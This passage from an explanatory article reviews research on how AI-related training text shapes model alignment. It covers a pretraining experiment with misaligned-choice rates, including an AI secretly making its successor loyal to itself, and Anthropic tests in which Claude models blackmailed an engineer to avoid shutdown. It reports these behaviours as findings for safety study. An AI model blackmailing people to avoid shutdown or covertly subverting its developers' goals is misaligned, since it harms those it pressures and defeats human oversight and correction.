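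They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In an example based on *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the goals of the AI designing it. The added documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

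| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI clearly matters, at least for a model of this size. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker than the headline result suggests. With two options, random choice would give the misaligned answer half the time, so both 45% and 51% are close to chance. The extra bad examples also made no difference to the second set of questions. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover.

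All four models then went through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The model that had seen extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later.

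The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter flagged about 9% of all the documents, including news and technical research as well as stories. A model could learn the same thing from a careful paper on how an AI might deceive its makers as from a novel about it. Choosing between two written options is also much simpler than acting in the world. Tice and colleagues had the resources to train each version only once.

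Anthropic has blamed fiction more directly. In earlier tests, its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, a plot similar to HAL's resistance to disconnection in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. They say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which is consistent with the idea that it was playing a part. In a broader statement quoted by The Next Web (2026), Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil".

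Neither statement rests on a test in which the company removed the fiction. Old films may have been the source of the bad behaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues also found that a gap in the company's own safety training allowed it. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which left Claude unprepared for situations in which it could act for itself.

Anthropic's remedy included more fiction, written by a model, in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its reasons. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. A model trained on them and on documents about the principles Claude should follow resorted to blackmail in 19% of tests instead of 65%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut rates of misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories matter, and warn that their tests can't rule out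 harmful behaviour in other situations.

These results give novelists little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and many of the added examples described an AI that considers doing harm and decides against it. A filter that searches for HAL's name would probably discard *2010* along with *2001*, although HAL behaves well in the sequel.
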